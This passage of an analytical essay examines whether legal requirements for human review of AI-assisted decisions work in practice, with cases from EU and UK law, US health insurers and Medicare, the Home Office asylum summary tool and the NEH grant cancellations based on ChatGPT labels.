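Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to submit new evidence, try other inputs on the model and learn whether equally good models disagree about them. The right to express a view supports submitting new evidence fairly well. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling gives some support to trying other inputs, though it concerns information about the effect of different inputs and doesn't require companies to open their models to the public. A right to learn whether equally good models disagree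 goes well beyond what the court held in either case.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers many decisions that people make with an AI's help, so its coverage depends less on whether the officer's involvement is genuine. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess who qualifies for essential benefits.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the office using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Neither article expressly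 requires that the officer have the source record, although it is hard to see how he could interpret Mrs Lind's summary correctly without it.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system and significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't have to be solely automated. The article doesn't give her a right to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

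The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the postponed duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as migration and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. A grace period may extend the exemption for systems already on the market.

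The right to an explanation in Article 86 seems to apply already. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and the postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so an office could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. Someone in Mrs Lind's position might have to go to court to find out whether the right applies.

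Even then, she could face another obstacle. Article 6 exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. A supplier could argue that summarising a file is preparatory. That argument would be weak for a system that also writes "Refuse", but stronger for one that makes no recommendation.

### "Meaningful" review in Britain and "individual" review in Arizona

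The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. When a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

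The word "meaningful" means that an office can't avoid the safeguards by having someone click "approve" without thinking. But the Act sets no minimum for what counts as meaningful. If Mrs Lind's officer reads the summary carefully but never opens the file, a lawyer could argue either way about whether that is enough.

The British and EU rules also have an awkward consequence. Once human involvement is good enough, the decision is no longer solely automated and these particular rights to contest it fall away. An office therefore has a reason to overstate how thorough its reviewers are. (Mrs Lind would still have any ordinary right of appeal under benefits law.)

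Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, applies when a health insurer plans to refuse a claim or prior authorisation (approval in advance of treatment) because the care isn't medically necessary. The insurer's medical director must first review the refusal individually, using independent medical judgement, and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The rule covers advice from both computers and colleagues, so nobody first has to prove that the decision was automated.

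A 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica shows why a legislature might insist on individual review. Over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna signed off on more than 300,000 refusals of claims that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's description of the process and said the process sped up routine payments.

The Arizona law would rule out a review like that, but it might not rule out one in which a director spends five minutes on an AI's summary, because he could say that he used his own judgement on what he read. The law would protect patients better if it also required him to consult the medical record.

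### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare, the American health programme mainly for people over 65, is testing a similar arrangement under federal rules. In the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, private companies use AI to assess prior authorisation requests for certain services. The test began in six states in January 2026.

The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, says licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision whenever a request doesn't meet Medicare's coverage requirements. Providers can resubmit a rejected request. But the agency pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a financial reason to refuse requests.

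In March, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued the government for records of the programme. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) write in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* that records released earlier showed delays and denials of care, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm. The group published more than 800 further pages in October 2026. EFF campaigns for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government, so its selection and reading of the records may be one-sided.

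The agency's assurance and EFF's findings could both be true, since a clinician may sign every refusal while patients wait too long or wrongly go without treatment. Neither the assurance nor the reported harms show how long clinicians spend on a request, whether they open the patient's record, or how often they reject the AI's recommendation. That information, along with a test of whether clinicians catch planted errors, would be much better evidence of human review than a clinician's licence.

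### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that laws like these wrongly assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors. Research suggests that people mostly can't. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that all of them make this assumption. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful.

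He concludes that if overseers can't do the job, requiring them gives a false sense of security. The requirement lets an agency adopt a system it couldn't otherwise justify, and it shifts blame for the system's errors from the agency and its supplier to the official who signed. In Mrs Lind's case, the office could say that a trained officer had approved the refusal, even though it had given him nothing that would have revealed the mistake.

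Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that tests support the kind of oversight the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

One reply is that he generalises from badly designed oversight. An agency could try to meet the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. The evidence on speech recognition supports this, since transcriptionists removed most of the serious errors when they had a recording. But the radiologists and physicians in planted-error tests often had the evidence in front of them and still followed wrong advice, so providing the source record is not always enough.

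Johann Laux gives a second reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, proposing to treat AI overseers the way democracies treat officials. Democracies guard against incompetence and dishonesty by requiring officials to give reasons, limiting their terms and powers, having them decide in groups and letting courts review what they do. Under Laux's proposal, someone would also oversee the overseers. This could catch the officer who never opens a file, though it would take more resources. A second person who sees only the same summary would add very little.

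A third proposal, from *How AI Can Learn from the Law* (Cohen and colleagues, 2023), is that an AI decide first and human experts judge only the appeals. The experts would have fewer cases, more time for each, and new information from the person affected. This might work better for Mrs Lind than review by a hurried officer, because her appeal would mention the gate. It wouldn't help people who didn't appeal.

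Green's claim that people can't do the task seems too broad, because their ability depends on the task and on what they can check. His demand for evidence is harder to answer, because none of the laws above expressly requires an office to measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch. His political conclusion is plausible, but he supports it with argument and examples. A different kind of study would be needed to show how often a promise of human review leads an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

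### What overturned appeals show

The reversal rate on appeal covers only the decisions that people contest, so a high rate doesn't show that most of the original decisions were wrong. A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth concerned an AI tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. The complaint alleged that the tool had a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. It also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so even if both figures are right, the alleged error rate leaves out nearly all policyholders. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

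There are better figures for prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare pays for. They cover all refusals, whether or not an AI was involved. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, insurers made nearly 50 million decisions in 2023 and refused 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients and providers appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

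About 306,000 appeals succeeded, which is 82% of appeals, nearly 10% of refusals and 0.6% of all decisions. None of these percentages is the error rate. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if everyone who didn't appeal was rightly refused, to 97.9%, if none of them were.

The overturn rate depends on who appeals. Let e be the share of refusals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and b the share of rightly refused people who do. If the appeal panel is always right, it overturns

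e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

of the appeals it hears. Suppose an office makes 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. If 40% of the wrongly refused people appeal and 2% of the others do, the panel hears 40 good appeals and 18 bad ones. It overturns 69% of them, although only 10% of the refusals were wrong.

The overturn rate on appeal can also be lower than the error rate among all refusals. People who can hardly leave the house may find it especially hard to appeal against losing a mobility allowance. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong, and 5% of the wrongly refused people appeal, compared with 10% of the others. The panel hears 15 valid appeals and 70 invalid ones. If it decides them all correctly, it overturns 18% of the refusals it reviews, although 30% of all refusals were wrong.

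A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence then available. A doctor may have since sent in a missing test result, in which case the first decision may have been what Freiesleben and colleagues call epistemically correct. Panels also make mistakes, and an insurer may give in because fighting a small claim costs more than paying it. Appeals reveal almost nothing about wrongful awards, because applicants have no reason to appeal against an award they shouldn't have received.

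A random sample avoids most of these problems. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reported on a sample of prior authorisation refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers with the case files found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, far below the proportion of appeals that succeed. The two figures come from different years and use different standards, but much of the gap is probably because people tend to appeal when they have a good case. If 13% of the 3.2 million refusals in 2023 were also wrong, there would have been about 416,000 wrong refusals, more than all the successful appeals that year.

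Successful appeals still help the office find out what goes wrong. If it records why each one succeeded, it can separate appeals won on new evidence from those won on evidence already in the file. If ten claimants won because of a passage the summary omitted, the office would have good reason to search other files for the same fault.

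## Two government uses: asylum summaries in Britain and cancelled grants in the United States

An office can check its other files for the same fault only if it kept its AI's outputs and someone compares them with the evidence. In an American lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants, a federal court had the AI's prompts and outputs. In Britain, asylum seekers can't check the AI summaries of their interviews because the Home Office doesn't show them the summaries.

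### The pilot of the asylum tool

Caseworkers at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decide whether a claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country. Much depends on an interview, whose transcript can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026, all caseworkers have had a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), which uses a language model to condense the transcript. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises the department's notes on claimants' home countries.

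The Home Office tested ACS in two eight-week phases in 2024, in two offices that happened to be available. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. Together, the groups logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. On average, caseworkers with the tool spent 23 minutes less reviewing a transcript, a 32% reduction. That implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

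In the pilot, technical specialists checked each summary before any caseworker saw it. They removed 9% of the summaries for being inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. Since the rollout, specialists have checked only a small sample, so the pilot's results on decision quality don't necessarily apply to the tool as caseworkers now use it.

Those results were also imprecise. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from each group, upheld a similar proportion in both, and reported no fault that they connected with the tool. The Home Office doesn't state how many decisions they reviewed. Suppose one decision in ten failed in each group. Even if the assessors had reviewed all 429 logged cases, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been

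1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/334 + 0.1 × 0.9/95) ≈ 0.07,

or seven percentage points either way. The tool could have made decisions noticeably worse, or better, without this comparison revealing it.

Assessors might also have struggled to trace a fault to the tool. If a decision doesn't account for something the claimant said, they can't tell from the decision alone whether the summary left it out or the caseworker missed it in the transcript.

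The evaluators interviewed caseworkers to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries. None of the 11 interviewed after the second phase thought the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, since someone with automation bias may well not notice it. The specialists had just found a set of real faulty summaries. The Home Office could have used these for a planted-error test on closed cases, without risk to any claimant.

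The survey figures come from 26 people who answered after the first phase. Only six answered after the second, and the evaluators left out their answers. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The evaluators also report that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people out of 26.

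The Home Office was fairly open about most of these limits. It warned that the two offices might not be typical, that the data were self-reported and that the numbers were too small to test fully whether the effects differed between groups. It recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and evaluating it again afterwards. But when asked in Parliament about error rates a week before the rollout, the asylum minister Alex Norris repeated the pilot's figures, according to *Asylum* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. He added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods.

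### The checks since April

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports figures the department has since disclosed under freedom of information law. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries after the rollout. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22%.

Illingworth doesn't account for the other 19. The second review, which covers any summary that a specialist fails or flags, may explain some of them. Reviewers have looked at 56 summaries at this stage. If these include all 45 failures, specialists must have flagged the other 11 without failing them. Those 11 could be among the 19, which would still leave eight unexplained.

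At the second review, 30 of the 56 failed. The failure rate is 22% if the first verdict counts, and about 15% of all 203 if a summary counts as failed only when the second reviewer also fails it. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true rate is probably 17% to 28% by the first measure and 11% to 20% by the second.

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, as saying that both rates are significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. They are higher, but they may not measure the same thing. In the pilot, specialists rejected summaries that were inaccurate or had information missing. The later checks use a different rule, so the tool may not have become any worse.

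Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced, so this figure is based on an estimate that it handled about 70,000 cases from April to July. The estimate is probably too high, because ACS became operational only on 27 April. Three months at 17,515 cases a month would be about 53,000 cases.

A random sample of 203 is large enough to show that failures are fairly common, whether it comes from 5,000 summaries or 50,000. But nobody removes the bad summaries outside the sample. Even if only half of the 53,000 cases involved a new summary, caseworkers would have received roughly 4,000 to 6,000 summaries that the specialists would have failed.

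Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth points out that voluntary reporting always undercounts problems, so the seven reports don't measure how many summaries were bad, but they suggest that most caseworkers who received a flawed summary either didn't notice the flaw or didn't report it.

The failure rate might fall if the Home Office changed the model. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, ACS runs on GPT-4o, which is well behind current models. The Home Office has publicly described it only as a large language model.

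### How a summary can omit a key fact and pass

The specialists mark each summary on five criteria, but a summary fails only if they judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score its consistency at 2 or below. Illingworth notes that a summary doesn't fail for a low score on relevance, the criterion that covers whether it left out the most important facts from the interview.

Suppose a claimant tells her interviewer that her former husband has threatened to kill her. Forty minutes later, she mentions that he is a police officer. His job may determine whether she could have gone to the police for protection, and so whether she qualifies as a refugee. A summary that includes the threat but omits his job could still easily pass review, because it would be consistent with the transcript and would show a caseworker what the claim is about.

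The rule makes the 22% a poor measure of how often summaries omit something important, and the true figure could be higher. The rule doesn't exclude omissions altogether, because a specialist could decide that a summary with a large enough gap is no use for orientation.

A reasonable argument for the rule is that a summary doesn't need to contain every decisive fact if it only introduces the case and every caseworker then reads the transcript. The rule's safety therefore depends on whether caseworkers read the transcript.

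### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

In another answer on Parallel Parliament, Norris told Parliament on 28 April that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that the tool is only an aid. In October, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that caseworkers use the tools only to help them navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

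Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reviewing the transcript, and concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that people read the summary instead of the transcript. If so, ministers can't claim the full saving and also maintain that nobody reads less.

But the summary could also save time by making the transcript easier to read. A caseworker reading 50 pages at a page a minute would need 50 minutes. Without a summary, she might spend another 22 minutes rereading early answers once she understood what the claim was about. With a summary, she would know this from the start and might not need to reread. She would have read every page in both cases, and the totals of 72 and 50 minutes are close to the pilot's 72 and 49. Some users did describe the summary as a refresher that oriented them to the basis of the claim.

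The averages would be the same if some caseworkers read everything and others skimmed. The pilot's logs recorded how long people took, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The orientation explanation is most convincing when the caseworker conducted the interview and needs only a reminder. High staff turnover probably makes this less common. The borders inspectorate found that 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after about 11 months in the job, Electronic Immigration Network reports. When an interviewer leaves before deciding a claim, a colleague who never met the claimant has to take over, and may read the summary before any other account of the claim. The inspectors also cited a management focus on productivity, compressed training and limited quality assurance, which could all make caseworkers more tempted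 to skim.

The pilot's summaries had no source references, so "navigation" is a less convincing description of what the tool does. The designers left the references out to keep the tool simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result.

In its routine quality checks, the department assesses whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted. That might catch someone who ignored a medical report, but it would be less likely to catch someone who read the summary closely and skimmed the transcript. A planted-error test, in which caseworkers receive summaries that leave out a decisive passage, would be more informative. If caseworkers still mentioned the passage in their decisions, the ministers would have good evidence for their position.

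Seeing the summary first may change how a caseworker reads the evidence, even if they read every page. In the breast-screening experiment that Sánchez reviews, readers could see the whole image but still found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed.

Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the system faster. It found that monthly initial decisions had fallen by about 42% since April, compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Both figures also depend on staff numbers and the mix of claims, so they don't show that ACS slowed decisions down. They also don't show whether caseworkers are reading the transcripts.

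### What claimants know, and the legal opinion

Asylum claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, wrote in August 2026 that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them that it has used AI on their claim. A claimant who has been refused asylum could therefore show that the decision overlooked part of the transcript without learning that the AI summary had also left it out.

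It isn't clear what records would be available if she did ask. In an earlier answer published on Parallel Parliament, the department said that it logs all questions put to "the tool" and can audit them. The context was the policy search tool, so the answer doesn't show whether the Home Office keeps each interview summary with the claimant's file.

Open Rights Group and two members of Parliament spent six months trying to find out more, through eleven parliamentary questions, two exchanges of letters with ministers and ten freedom of information requests. The Home Office refused five of the requests because of cost, and it has not released the ACS prompt. In June, the Information Commissioner decided that the department could also withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots, because the information concerned policy still in development and had been supplied in confidence (ICO,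 *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms, although the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have registered their own summarising tools. The Home Office told Illingworth's sources that it is completing its records retrospectively.

In March 2026, before the full rollout, Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. The lawyers start from a decision-maker's duty to consider all the material facts. They stress that both tools write new text instead of indexing existing text, so the tools may filter out something crucial before the caseworker starts. They also object that the Home Office published the 9% figure without explaining what it counted as accurate, or whether the errors were invented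 information or faults in summarising.

The lawyers conclude that failing to tell applicants about the AI is "likely to be unlawful" on grounds of procedural fairness, according to Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*. They say the Home Office may also be in breach of data protection law if a summary misstates someone's personal data and that person has no chance to correct it. Electronic Immigration Network reports their view that the department may have a heightened duty to investigate how the tools perform before using them on asylum claims. The lawyers add that it may not be meeting its duties under equality law.

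They also assess the tools against the government's own AI Playbook, under which departments should keep meaningful human control at the right stage and have suitable assurance in place. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office later confirmed that it had not followed the Playbook's principles and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots ended before the Playbook came out in February 2025, but both rollouts came after it.

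This is the opinion of lawyers working for a group that campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions, not a court ruling. The Home Office could reply that the transcript is the evidence, that claimants can correct it, and that a summary which doesn't influence the decision can't make the decision unfair. That reply would be fairly good if caseworkers always read the full transcript and the summary didn't affect how they read it, but it is much weaker if the summary determines what they look for. The data protection argument depends less on how caseworkers read, because a false statement about a claimant is inaccurate whether or not anyone relies on it.

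### Grants cancelled on ChatGPT's labels

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is an American federal agency that funds museums, films and research. In 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants. In May 2026, a federal court ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations were unconstitutional.

Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, describes how the government chose which grants to cancel. Shortly after his inauguration, President Trump ordered an end to funding for "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", usually shortened to DEI. Two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the administration had set up to cut spending and regulation, gave ChatGPT descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

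ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive and impactful experience". Its whole analysis of a study of how the plastics industry had influenced city policies was "#DEI". It flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans in Louisiana in 1873, because the film dealt with an event that had affected Black civil rights.

The plastics label looks like a plain mistake. The label on the Colfax film is harder to call wrong, because the question was whether a project related "at all" to DEI, and nearly anything about race might. Someone who checked the labels against the descriptions could have agreed with many of them. The main fault was in the question, which a person had written. Checking each label would not have revealed this, so a reviewer would have had to judge whether the criterion itself was sound.

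Human review gave little protection because the people reviewing the labels accepted the same criterion. One DOGE staff member testified that it was right to cancel the grant for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, because the film focused on Jewish cultures and women's voices. He may have deferred to ChatGPT at the time, but his testimony suggests that he agreed with it. A planted-error test would probably have missed the problem too, because its designers would have had to reject the criterion before they could count those labels as errors.

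### How the court reconstructed the decisions

The lawsuit brought together most of the evidence needed to reconstruct a decision: the staff's prompt, ChatGPT's answers about particular grants, often with reasons, the project descriptions, and testimony about what the staff did with the answers.

With this evidence, the court could trace a grant from its description to its cancellation. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by ending grants because of their supposed connection to disfavoured ideas, and had denied people equal protection by cancelling grants because they mentioned a particular race, gender or other protected group. Ascher considers such direct evidence of motive extremely rare in constitutional cases.

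If DOGE had kept only a list of cancelled grants, the government could have offered a neutral reason for each, such as cost or low priority. The plaintiffs would then have had to infer how the grants were chosen from a pattern across more than 1,400 projects. That would have been harder, though they might still have succeeded, since the pattern seems to have been strong.

The government argued that ChatGPT's outputs had only provided "context" and had not tainted the final decisions. The court rejected this argument, which it understood as an attempt to blame ChatGPT. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, then repeatedly used ChatGPT's labels and reasons to justify cancellations. Ascher quotes the court as saying that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

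This also meant that the court didn't need to know whether ChatGPT's stated reasons reflected how it had produced its answers. A reason like "#DEI" explains almost nothing about that. Officials had adopted the reasons as their own, so the court could judge the cancellations by them. The government would have had a better defence if someone had assessed each application separately and written down different reasons.

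Ascher criticises the administration's plans to cut regulations with AI, but he thinks language models can help agencies with tasks such as reviewing literature and finding weaknesses in a draft. He argues that an agency should use them only as far as its officials can meaningfully check the results, and that a task may be unsuitable if checking isn't feasible.

### What each case left for a reviewer

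| | Asylum summaries | Humanities grants |
|---|---|---|
| AI's output | A summary with no recommendation | A label, often with a short reason |
| Evidence for the person deciding | The full transcript, with a duty to read it | A description of each project |
| Prompt and outputs | Prompt withheld; unclear whether each summary stays on file | Both survived |
| Who has seen them | Caseworkers see the summaries; claimants don't | The court, during the lawsuit |
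| Who can overturn the decision | Usually a tribunal, if the claimant appeals | A federal court |
| Time taken | No ruling on the tool so far | Cancellations in 2025, ruling in May 2026 |

The British caseworkers were better placed to find an error because they had the source record and instructions to read it, while DOGE's staff, according to Ascher, adopted ChatGPT's labels wholesale. It was easier to prove what had gone wrong in the American case because the prompt and outputs survived and a court examined them.

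The British government's claim that ACS only assists resembles the American claim that ChatGPT only provided context. The American court could test the American claim against records of what officials had done, but nobody outside the Home Office can yet test the British claim in this way. The British claim is more plausible to begin with, though, because a summary without a recommendation leaves the caseworker more to decide.

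A successful asylum appeal may not expose a fault in ACS, because the tribunal can decide from the transcript and the claimant's evidence without anyone mentioning a summary. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration could examine the tools more broadly. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, but has not confirmed an inspection. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations.

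People whose grants were cancelled also had to wait for a correction. Ascher gives only the year of the cancellations, 2025, so the ruling came at least four months later, and more than a year later for any grants cancelled in the first months of 2025. A museum or film-maker may have had to abandon a project by then. An asylum claimant who waits that long for a correction may face much worse, including removal to the country she fled if her appeal fails.

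The American ruling could cover hundreds of decisions at once because DOGE had asked the same question about every grant, so a court that rejected the question had reason to reject all the answers that depended on it. An omission in one asylum summary is much weaker evidence about the next. Even if the ACS prompt were sensible, someone would still have to compare individual summaries with their transcripts.

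Claimants are well placed to do this. The Home Office already lets them correct the interview record, so it could send them the summary as well. Many would report omissions that don't matter, and caseworkers would need time to deal with these. Claimants without a lawyer or much English would need help. But the woman in the invented example would notice at once that the summary didn't mention her former husband's job, and she could tell the caseworker before the decision.
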